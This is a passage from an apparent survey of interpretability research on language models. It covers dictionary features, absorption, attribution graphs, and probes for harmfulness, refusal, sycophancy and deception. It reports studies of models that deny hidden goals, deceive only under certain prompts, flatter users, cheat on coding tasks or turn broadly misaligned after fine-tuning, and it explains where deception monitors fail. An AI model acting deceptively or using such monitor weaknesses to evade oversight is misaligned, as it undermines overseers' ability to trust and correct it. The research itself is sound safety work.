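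Most of this evidence comes from simulations or simple rendered scenes, but *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations* (2026) uses natural images, with tasks built from the features of a sparse autoencoder. Networks that worked out each task from a few examples usually developed more human-like representations than networks that learned the same tasks with a fixed head for each. Replacing the tasks with less disentangled ones reduced the benefit. These results suggest that the choice of tasks and the way a network learns them both matter, although resemblance to human judgements is not the same as separability.

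The theorem assumes that the scrambling function loses no information, but real inputs may lose some. For example, a chemistry student and a poisoner can send the same question, word for word. If harmfulness means the sender's intention, the two requests differ in harmfulness but have identical text, so no set of tasks on the text alone can separate them.

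## Language model features used for many outputs

Most of these experiments used networks with no more than a few dozen outputs. A language model's output layer scores tens of thousands of tokens, and the model reuses this layer for each token it writes.

A feature explains why a language model chose one token over another only if it affects the two tokens' scores differently. If a feature for French text raises the score of every French token equally, "because the text is French" explains why the model wrote "chien" rather than "dog", but not why it wrote "chien" rather than "chat".

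Gurnee and colleagues computed the readout weights of neurons that are always active on punctuation at the end of a sentence. These neurons raise the scores of most capitalised tokens, especially words like "However" and "Finally", and lower the scores of most lowercase tokens. But they also lower the scores of many proper nouns and raise those of "amazon" and "wordpress", probably because full stops also appear inside web addresses. Few people would guess the link to web addresses from the label "end of sentence".

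### Evidence from single neurons

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes to look for more than 100 properties of text in seven language models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. A sparse probe is a simple classifier that may use only k neurons.

Some neurons seemed to have a single meaning. One was active on French text and almost nowhere else. Setting a French neuron to zero in the smallest model (about 12,000 neurons) raised the prediction loss on French text by 8% on average and hardly affected other text. In the largest model (about 524,000 neurons), removing one such neuron raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%, presumably because other neurons carry much of the same information. A French neuron can help to predict any French word, so many outputs share the concept it represents.

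Other neurons were polysemantic. For each of 21 compound words, such as "prime factors", the probes found neurons that almost perfectly distinguished the compound from its two words used separately. On a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. When Gurnee and colleagues searched 10 billion tokens for the 20 strongest activations of one such neuron, 16 were on German words that begin with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those 20 would have labeled it as a neuron for that fragment of German.

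High test scores can mislead in the same way. A neuron that seemed to detect research paper titles scored above 0.95 out of 1 on its probing test, yet more than half of its activations in the raw data were on other text, mostly section titles. The test compared paper titles with random tokens, few of which are section titles, so it barely measured whether the neuron also responded to those.

### What activates a feature and what it promotes

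Liu and Deng point out that the usual descriptions of dictionary features, which are written after training, cover only what activates the features. The descriptions may therefore be wrong about a feature's outputs.

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They generated one description of each feature from the texts that activated it most and another from the tokens with its highest and lowest readout weights. They then tested each description in two ways. In the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average than the other five. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model wrote, then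 did the same with two other features. A judge model then chose which of the three sets of texts fitted the description. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

Descriptions based on activating texts generally did better on the input test, while those based on readout weights generally did better on the output test. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 86% of the descriptions based on activating texts passed the input test, compared with 71% of those based on readout weights. For one group of dictionary features in Gemma 2, 56.5% of the descriptions based on readout weights passed the output test, compared with 49% of those based on activating texts. That gap is modest, and even the better descriptions failed nearly half the time. Combining both kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests.

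Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the input and output descriptions of 100 features by hand, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two were similar for 41 features. For 23, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and for another 23, they described different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. One feature whose descriptions made sense together is active on text about business competition and promotes words about war. It seems to produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". An auditor would classify it as commerce if given only the input description, but might worry about violence if given only the output description.

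*Circuit Insights* (2025) also combines input and output descriptions. One example is a neuron that activates on the word "on" and promotes "behalf". According to the paper, lists of promoted tokens often include unrelated ones, so an output description needs some filtering.

### Why the difference matters for steering

Steering means amplifying a feature while the model writes, to push the text towards a concept. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested whether a feature's inputs are a good guide to which ones will work. They gave each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens with its highest readout weights. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, they amplified the feature strongly after the neutral words "In my experience," and computed

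(1 − r / V) p

where p is the probability of the best-placed of the 20 tokens, r is its rank among all tokens and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in this quantity over its value without steering.

In one study, researchers scored 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few features scored high on both.

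A feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Weak steering with it had no effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". The feature apparently indicates that the previous word was "primary", so the model writes what usually comes next. A feature for "hair" had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Each feature has its own word at the top of its token list, so even an output description based on readout weights can fail to predict the effect of steering.

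Arad and colleagues then dropped the features with low output scores and repeated a test from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. It combines ratings of whether the text includes the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All features, in the repeat | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
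| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold, which is roughly right compared with the first row. Compared with their own repeat, the gain is 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31, and the rest of the reported gain comes from differences between the two runs. AxBench also pairs each concept with one feature, so dropping a feature drops its concept from the average. The result therefore shows that the output score predicts which features will steer well, but it doesn't provide a way to steer towards the dropped concepts.

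### Splitting and absorption

A description can also fail because the dictionary divides a concept in an unexpected way. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this using the first letter of a word, a concept whose correct answers are known. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and trained linear probes to read the letter from the model's activations. They then looked for dictionary features that could also identify the letter.

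Sometimes several features each represented part of one concept, which is called feature splitting. For example, one dictionary had separate features for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L". Splitting does little harm if a researcher finds all the parts, and the finer features are more useful for some purposes. Neurons seem to split in a similar way as models grow. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a large model may replace a general neuron for words in capitals with separate neurons for abbreviations, programming constants and shouting.

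Feature absorption is harder to notice. One feature looked like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 out of 1 (the score reflects both missed cases and false alarms). It was active on most such words but not on "short", where a second feature, active on variants of that word, replaced it. The second feature's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe's, about a fifth of the first feature's similarity. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the first feature was on other S words, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction.

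To check that the model used the S component of the "short" feature's direction, Chanin and colleagues switched the feature off, which greatly reduced the model's preference for the letter S. When they removed the S component first, switching off the feature had almost no effect. The model was therefore also using the feature for spelling, which the name "short" doesn't indicate.

The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have orthogonal directions of length 1, and both are present with a strength of 1. Two separate features need an activation of 1 each, so a penalty on the sum of activations is 2. A single feature that points halfway between the two directions reconstructs the same vector with an activation of √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41. The dictionary therefore uses the combined feature for "short" and leaves the general "starts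 with S" feature inactive. Two birds that often appear together are merged for the same reason, but here the overlap is one-sided, because "short" always starts with S while most S words are not "short".

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with four known features. When all four occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered them. They then made one feature, present on 5% of inputs, occur only alongside a more general feature, present on 25%. The autoencoder's version of the general feature then did not activate when both were present, which was a fifth of the cases where it should have been active.

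Absorption occurred in every dictionary tested on a language model, with more of it in wider and sparser ones. The measure counts a case only if the general features are completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominates, so it probably misses many. These gaps are worse for a monitor than a uniformly weak signal, because an alarm built on a feature for deception could work on most examples and miss one particular kind.

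Feature splitting also makes steering harder. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features whose activations best track a behaviour are often not the best set for steering, and that adding related, split-off features can help.

### What newer dictionaries improved

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training objective so that a general feature has a reason to stay intact. Their dictionary for Gemma 2 2B has 65,536 features. The first 2,048 must rebuild the activations as well as they can by themselves, as must the first 6,144, and so on up to the full set. The loss adds up the errors of all five nested dictionaries:

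L = Σ_m ‖h − ĥ_m‖²

where ĥ_m is the reconstruction from the first m features (a small extra term keeps features from going unused). If a general feature among the first 2,048 stopped responding to "short", the smallest dictionary would usually have no specific feature to cover the gap, and its error would rise.

With about 40 active features per token, the results were:

| | Standard dictionary | Nested dictionary |
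|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

In a test closer to measuring separability, Bussmann and colleagues also switched off the features for one class and checked whether classifiers for the other classes performed worse. The nested dictionaries clearly outperformed the standard ones, though they took about 50% longer to train.

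*HiPACE* (2026) argues that, if the first feature in these dictionaries does represent the general concept, the dictionary uses a feature for a specific concept only when doing so reduces the error by more than the sparsity penalty for one more active feature. Under a heavy penalty, the specific concept would then disappear. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) says that nested training doesn't guarantee the same features in every training run, so a feature an auditor relies on may be missing from the next dictionary.

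*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. Each specific feature has a parent feature and can be active only when the parent is. On GPT-2 small, these dictionaries did about as well as nested dictionaries on feature splitting and absorption, and they contained many more pairs in which the specific feature really was a case of the general one.

To identify such pairs, Cao and colleagues require both shared activity and a parent direction that matches the specific concept, which they locate with a probe. In one dictionary, a feature for time words such as "today" and "morning" was faintly active whenever a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" was, so by activity alone the party names would count as a kind of time word. Some of their pairs still fail the direction check, and their dictionaries have more features that are never active than other designs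 do.

It is unclear how far these gains extend beyond the benchmarks. The absorption rate is measured on a spelling task, where every word has a known first letter, and no equally complete set of labels exists for harmfulness. Shi and colleagues also cite an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which dictionaries with nearly random directions scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

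### One addition feature, many kinds of text

Even a feature with a single, well-described meaning can serve many outputs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024.

The researchers used attribution graphs, a method from the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*. The method first trains a replacement model, which uses 30 million sparse features in place of the original's neurons. For a single prompt, the graph shows the active features as nodes and their effects on later features and on the output as edges. Like a contribution in the last layer, an edge depends on both fixed weights and how active the feature is on that prompt. The researchers remove the weak nodes and edges and group features with related meanings.

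On the prompt "36+59=", the graph shows two parallel routes. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other finds the last digit, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. This feature activates others for sums that end in 5, and the two routes together give 95.

The same addition feature is active in texts that contain no plus sign. In a table of astronomical observations, one observation began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted that this one would end at minute 45. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's answer changed to 1998, as we would expect if the feature supplies the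 last digit.

Suppressing the feature had only a weak direct effect on the predicted year. The feature acted mostly through later features for the sum and for the digit to write, so a list of the tokens it directly promotes would understate its effect.

### How a graph shows which use applies

The edges show where a feature's influence went on one prompt. On "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for "4 + 5" push the model to write 9, as they would if the sum were the whole problem. Other features respond to the multiplication that follows. When these are active, the "4 + 5" features also contribute to a computation that uses 9 as an intermediate step, and the model answers 27. A developer who saw only that the "4 + 5" features were active could not tell whether 9 was the answer or a step towards it.

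A feature can be active on a prompt without having much influence on the output. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they judged to be shared between languages, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to stay in all three graphs after pruning.

Sometimes only part of a feature's meaning matters. When the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, one of the features involved usually responds to text about law and government in Texas. Here the connection to Texas matters, and the connection to law is largely irrelevant. The opposite could be true for a legal question, so a name that is correct for the feature in general may emphasize the wrong part of its meaning in a particular explanation.

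The same prompt also activates a feature that is typically active just before the word "Austin", but the graph shows that this feature lowers the score for "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence. A description based on the inputs that activate this feature would wrongly suggest that it helps to produce the word.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are from that quarter. The replacement model doesn't fully reproduce the original, so each graph has error nodes that nobody can interpret. The method also takes the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. In the test with opposites, the features for "opposite" influenced those for "large" mainly by changing which tokens the attention heads attended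 to, and the graph could not show this step. Later versions of the method partly fix this by tracing attention scores back to features.

A graph can also lead to the correct output through steps that the original model does not use. *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* tests the type of replacement model that Lindsey and colleagues used on a small network with a known mechanism. The replacement turned a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step effects, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. For a shared feature, this could hide the intermediate step at which two uses separate. Experiments on the original model, such as the change from 1995 to 1998, are therefore better evidence than the graph alone.

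Each graph also covers a single prompt. It can show that the addition feature helped predict the year in a citation, but it doesn't list the feature's other uses. Feature splitting may hide some of these uses by dividing one mechanism among several features. The researchers found the tables and citations by reading texts on which the feature was active.

### Captions without a list of labels

ProtoPNet assigns each prototype to one of 200 bird species fixed in advance, so the prototype's caption names an output. The caption "French text" on a language model's feature names an input, and nothing in training limits which outputs the feature can affect. ProtoSSL also names its prototypes once training is finished, but it chooses from a list of diagnoses and assigns no prototype to more than one. People who name language model features have no such list, and the names they choose depend on which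 texts they searched. Gur-Arieh and colleagues showed this with features that had seemed never to be active. Prompts built from the tokens these features promote or suppress activated 62% of the features in one part of Gemma 2 and 9% in another.

Printing the readout weights fixed the explanation of the wing-bar unit, but a language model feature has too many readout weights for anyone to read. The outputs that matter for oversight are also seldom single tokens. Both refusals and helpful answers can begin with "I", "Sorry" or "Unfortunately". To find out whether a feature is used for refusals, a researcher has to decide which whole responses count as refusals, then change the feature and measure how often the model gives those responses.

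## Whether harmfulness, refusal and deception are separate inside language models

A monitor for harmfulness or deception usually measures a direction in the model's activations. Researchers find this direction by collecting examples with and without the concept, then either subtracting one set's average activation from the other's or training a linear probe on the two sets. The direction reflects everything that differs between the sets. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for instance, uses the standard method for finding a "refusal direction", which compares 450 harmful prompts with 450 harmless ones. Chat models refuse most harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones, so this comparison mixes refusal with harmfulness.

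Suppose a harmful request adds a vector u to a model's activations and an upcoming refusal adds a vector v, where u and v are orthogonal and have length 1. The activations for refused harmful prompts and answered harmless prompts then differ by u + v. A probe along this direction gives a score of 2 to a harmful request that the model refuses, and a score of 1 to both a harmful request that it answers and a harmless request that it refuses. A monitor using this probe should raise an alarm for the answered harmful request and not for the refused harmless one, but it can't tell them apart. Comparing answered harmful prompts with answered harmless prompts solves this problem, because their activations differ only by u.

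Two concepts inside a language model can be separate in the sense that a probe can measure one while the other varies, or in the sense that an intervention can change one without changing the other. Either can be true without the other.

### Harmfulness and refusal

If a model used one unit for both harmfulness and refusal, a monitor reading that unit would miss harmful requests that the model answers, which are the ones that matter most. A developer who turned the unit down to stop needless refusals would also weaken the model's recognition of harm.

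Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful and harmless requests, including both refused and answered examples of each. They read the activations of Llama and Qwen chat models at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes a few formatting tokens later. At each token, they located the cluster of refused harmful requests and the cluster of answered harmless ones, then checked which cluster the answered harmful requests and the refused harmless requests were closer to.

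At the end of the instruction, requests tended to group by harmfulness, even when the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the prompt, they grouped instead by whether the model answered or refused. The two concepts could therefore be read separately, though at different tokens. On harmful requests phrased persuasively, a classifier built on Qwen2's harmfulness clusters was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier. However, one direction may not cover every kind of harm, because the harmfulness direction varied more between risk categories than the refusal direction did.

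It was harder to show that the two concepts can be changed separately, because adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

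The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than trigger refusals, since a refusal would not begin with "Certainly". The result for the refusal direction is weaker. In comments on an online summary of the work, the researchers say this direction may mostly promote the tokens models use to refuse. If "No" is one of them, the direction could have changed the model's judgement of harm without changing its answer, because it would also have promoted "No". Swapping the two answer words would test this.

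Replications have been mixed. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, examined four open models, the newest from 2025. In GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, the harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction had a cosine of only 0.16 with the refusal direction at a later token. But a refusal direction taken at the end of the instruction had a cosine of 0.977 with the harmfulness direction (after rescaling the activations). Reblitz-Richardson attributes this high similarity to computing both directions from largely the same contrast between prompts. Whether the two concepts look separate in the same model can therefore depend on the prompts and token used.

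The test with the appended question gave a similar result in Qwen2.5-14B, where adding the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of the answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 23% at first, but none when Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test with pushes of equal size and a random direction for comparison.

### Sycophantic agreement, honest agreement and praise

A sycophantic model flatters users or agrees with them when they are wrong. If it used one unit for all agreement, reducing sycophancy would also make it contradict users who are right. If sycophantic agreement and flattery shared a unit, a developer could fix both by training against either. If they use separate units, a model that has stopped agreeing with false claims may flatter users as much as before.

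In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) designed examples to separate agreeing with a user's claim from praising the user. For example, a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks for the answer. The researchers independently varied whether the claim was true and whether the reply contained praise, such as "You are fantastic". They kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the user made no claim, so that they would not mistake ignorance for sycophancy.

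In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and honest agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose moderately after layer 30. The praise direction's cosine with each of them stayed below 0.2 in all layers. A monitor could therefore single out sycophantic agreement at a middle layer, but at an early layer it would detect agreement of any kind.

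The researchers then added each direction and measured all three behaviours. The table gives the average change in the intended behaviour in percentage points, with the largest change in either of the other two in brackets:

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Honest agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
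| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

This is the section's clearest case of concepts that can be both read and changed separately, at least on simple questions. On a benchmark of longer conversations, the sycophancy direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, and the honest-agreement direction only 0.02 turns earlier. But the two directions added similar numbers of reversals per conversation, 0.14 and 0.10. Vennemeyer and colleagues describe the effects of the honest-agreement direction as negligible, which fits only the result for how early the model gave in.

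It is also unclear what the sycophancy direction represents. The model repeats the user's answer in both sycophantic and honest agreement, but the answer is false in the first case and true in the second, so the direction could partly represent stating falsehoods. Testing it on wrong answers that contradict the user would help to decide, since these are false but not sycophantic.

Later work divides these behaviours further. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that one set of attention heads carries an opinion the user has stated, while a different set suppresses the model's correct answer when the user asks "Are you sure?" The praise result may also be narrower than it seems, because most sycophantic praise exaggerates the quality of what users have produced, according to *Sycophantic Praise* (2026). Inflated praise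 for an essay's argument is much closer to agreement than "You are fantastic" is, so praise and agreement may be harder to separate in such cases.

### Deceiving and discussing deception

A monitor that did not distinguish deceiving from discussing deception would raise false alarms when a model wrote a crime novel, explained how fraud works or admitted a mistake. Its operators would have to raise the alarm threshold to avoid these, and the monitor would then miss more real deception.

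Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained an influential probe on pairs of prompts. In each pair, the model receives the same factual statement, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive, and the probe learns to tell which instruction preceded the statement. Deception and an instruction to deceive therefore always occur together in these data. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that such probes had reached AUCs above 0.96 on tests such as concealed insider trading.

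Natarajan and colleagues tested the same kind of probe with Gemma 2 9B on ten other sets of honest and deceptive replies, where it averaged 0.689. It flagged many harmless pieces of fiction, as well as an honest answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson with instructions to protect the company. They suggest that the probe may respond to telling the truth when the role calls for a lie. A probe trained on instructions about overt lies classified that answer correctly. Picking the best of 16 specialised probes for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this requires knowing the results beforehand.

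*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which researchers inserted replies that made no claim about the fact in question and so could not be lies. Probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions still distinguished the two instructions. A high AUC on such pairs is therefore not evidence that a probe detects lying.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested older probes on examples in which truth and its usual companions disagree. In one test, models played characters such as a flat-earther. True answers came from the ordinary assistant and false ones from the character, so a probe could succeed by recognising the character's prompt. The researchers then placed both answers after the same character prompt. In another test, the true answer broke a formatting rule and the false one followed it. Asked for 7 + 6 in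 square brackets, the model's reply was either "(13)" or "[11]". These are the AUCs for five probes on Llama 3.3 70B, where 0.5 is chance and lower values mean that false answers usually looked more truthful:

| Training data | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
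| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| True and false statements | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| True and false statements, plus orders to answer falsely | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The middle column is open to interpretation. von Klinski and colleagues count any statement that contradicts the ordinary assistant's answers as a lie, but a model role-playing a flat-earther may not be trying to mislead anyone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that it is unclear whether such role-play is strategic deception, and that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. The last column is harder to excuse, because 7 + 6 is not 11 under any interpretation. The older probes had apparently learned to detect disobedience.

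The probe in the bottom row was trained on examples in which obeying meant giving a false answer, so its perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising. Its success with the character prompts is better evidence that the added examples helped. The older probes failed similarly on Gemma 4 31B, a model from 2026. The "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect when truth conflicted with obedience but scored 0.17 with the character prompts, so some other feature that usually accompanies truth must be causing its errors there.

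Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 conversations, many of which separate lying from talking about lying. A typical one ends with a question about the assistant's earlier answer, and the label depends only on the final reply:

| Earlier answer | Reply to "Did you answer accurately?" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | Honest |
| True | No | Falsehood |
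| False | No | Honest |
| False | Yes | Falsehood |

In the third row, the assistant honestly admits to a false answer. A probe that reacted to any sign of deception in the conversation would get this row wrong.

They then tested the probes on versions of Qwen3.6-27B that had been separately trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. In one comparison, two versions denied the same goal, which only one of them had. The conversations had the same form, yet a probe caught 94% of the false denials and flagged only 3% of the true ones. Since this compares two different models, the probe might have detected which model was answering rather than whether it was lying. Another test avoided this problem by having each version deny both its own goal and goals it didn't have. The AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight versions, but 0.83, 0.81 and 0.63 for the others. Asking the model a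 follow-up question and comparing how likely it was to admit or deny the lie worked about as well, with a median AUC of 0.91 for both methods.

One version of the model promoted a fictional cloud provider, but only when the prompt described the user as a business customer. With that prompt, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials at a false-positive rate of 2%. With a prompt for free users, the probe caught 2%, no more than chance, so an auditor who tested only that prompt would not detect the deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in that setting.

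Even a low false-positive rate can make a monitor hard to use. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, a monitor that catches 94% of lies and flags 3% of honest replies will raise about 3,090 alarms per 100,000 replies, of which 94 are correct. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but can miss much more deception. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements had an AUC of 0.979 and caught 57% of deceptive task records when it flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 19% when it flagged 1%. The test also used one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, to read records produced by another, Gemini, so the probe was detecting signs of deception in the text GLM read rather than inside the model that wrote it.

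### One persona feature behind many behaviours

Researchers sometimes ask whether one internal concept drives many kinds of misbehaviour. Fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) can change a model's behaviour far beyond the topic of the data. After OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad car maintenance advice, it suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. This spread of misbehaviour beyond the training topic is called emergent misalignment.

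Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to look for the cause of emergent misalignment. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning and steered the model with each. Ten had the strongest effect on misalignment, led by one they call the "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

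The feature looks like a shared concept, with a fairly clear meaning and many effects. A developer therefore can't predict from a label such as "toxic persona" which misbehaviour to expect. Amplifying the feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while amplifying a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Different training data also raised different combinations of the ten features.

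The experiments included good advice on the same subjects, so the subject matter can't explain the rise in the feature. The feature also rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the misalignment score stayed at zero. It rose again in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored zero on the main test but had become more deceptive in other ways. The feature is useful as an early warning, but a follow-up investigation would be needed to find out what, if anything, had gone wrong.

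Two papers from 2026 support the general account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* reports that, in several models, fine-tuning on bad data amplified features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play and suppressed features for refusal and empathy. But most of the features that changed strongly had nothing obvious to do with alignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* located a small set of persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning, then intervened on them and compared the results with interventions on random directions. This is stronger evidence that fine-tuning uses something the model already has than finding a feature afterwards would be.

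### Reading against changing

When two directions are orthogonal, moving the activations along one doesn't change their projection onto the other in that layer. Later layers can still combine the two concepts, and *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* shows that orthogonal directions are not necessarily independent under intervention.

In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal and moral judgement seem to be linked even though their directions are nearly orthogonal. Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.08 between the model's refusal direction and a direction for moral judgement, a broader concept than harmfulness. Removing the refusal direction lowered the model's accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions left it at 75%. In OLMo-3-7B, the cosine was 0.10, but removing the refusal direction hardly affected moral judgement. A developer could not have predicted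 this difference from the cosines, which were nearly identical.

A direction can also change behaviour but be of little use for predicting it. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, studied Llama-3.1-70B both when it was told to deceive and when it only had an incentive to. During the reply, the deception directions from the two settings partly overlapped, with a cosine of about 0.5. Probes also worked best during the reply. At the last token of the prompt, a probe could barely predict spontaneous deception (AUC 0.60), but directions taken from that token were the best for steering. An average difference between honest and deceptive examples may be too small to classify single prompts and still have a large effect when a researcher amplifies it.

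Subtracting the instructed-deception direction from that token turned 97% of spontaneous fabrications into honest answers. Subtracting random directions of the same size did so for 35%, so disturbing the model in any direction accounts for part of the effect.

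## Training methods that reserve units for a chosen concept

Probes and dictionary features locate a concept after training, when the model may already have merged it with something else. A developer can instead pick a unit before training and try to make it represent the concept. ProtoECGNet's separate branches and ProtoSSL's exclusive assignment are mild versions of this, since they fix which labels a prototype belongs to but don't fully control what it responds to. Stronger methods control what a unit learns by giving it its own labels or limiting which examples can change it.

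### Predicting labels from named concepts

A concept bottleneck model works in two steps. An encoder g turns the input x into a score for each of several named concepts, such as "wing bar" and "eye ring", and a head f predicts the label from those scores alone:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

People have to label the training examples for every concept as well as for the final answer. In return, every unit in the bottleneck has a name, and if the head is linear, each unit also has one readout weight per label that anyone can inspect. A user who sees that the model has missed a wing bar can set the wing-bar score to 1 and get a new prediction.

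*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2025) describes three ways to train such a model. In independent training, the encoder learns from the concept labels and the head learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, the head learns from the encoder's scores instead. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising λL_c + L_y, where L_c is the concept loss, L_y is the label loss, and λ weights the concept loss. The gradient of the label loss then reaches the concept scores and pushes them to carry any information that helps predict the label, even if it is unrelated to the concept.

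### Extra information in a concept's score

Researchers call this extra information leakage. Suppose birds A and B have a wing bar, bird C does not, and "wing bar" is the only concept. The encoder gives every photograph of a species the same score:

| Bird | Photographs | True concept | Encoder's score | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| B | 25 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| C | 50 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

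The encoder is right about the wing bar every time. A head that receives the rounded scores can't tell A from B, so it gets at most 75 of the 100 photographs right, while a head that receives the raw scores can get them all right by learning that 0.95 means A and 0.75 means B. The encoder has evidently picked up some other difference, such as beak colour, and the raw scores reflect it. The unit is still labelled "wing bar" even though it tracks both features, so "B, because of the wing bar" is a false explanation.

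With leakage, correcting a concept score can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. If a user sees the wing bar in a photograph of B and raises the wing bar score from 0.75 to 1, the answer changes from B to A.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that the soft score ĉ adds about the label y for someone who already knows the hard concept c:

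I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is entropy, the remaining uncertainty in bits. Knowing c leaves one bit of uncertainty on the 50 photographs with a wing bar and none on the others, so the average is 0.5 bits. The raw score removes all of this remaining uncertainty, so the leakage is 0.5 bits.

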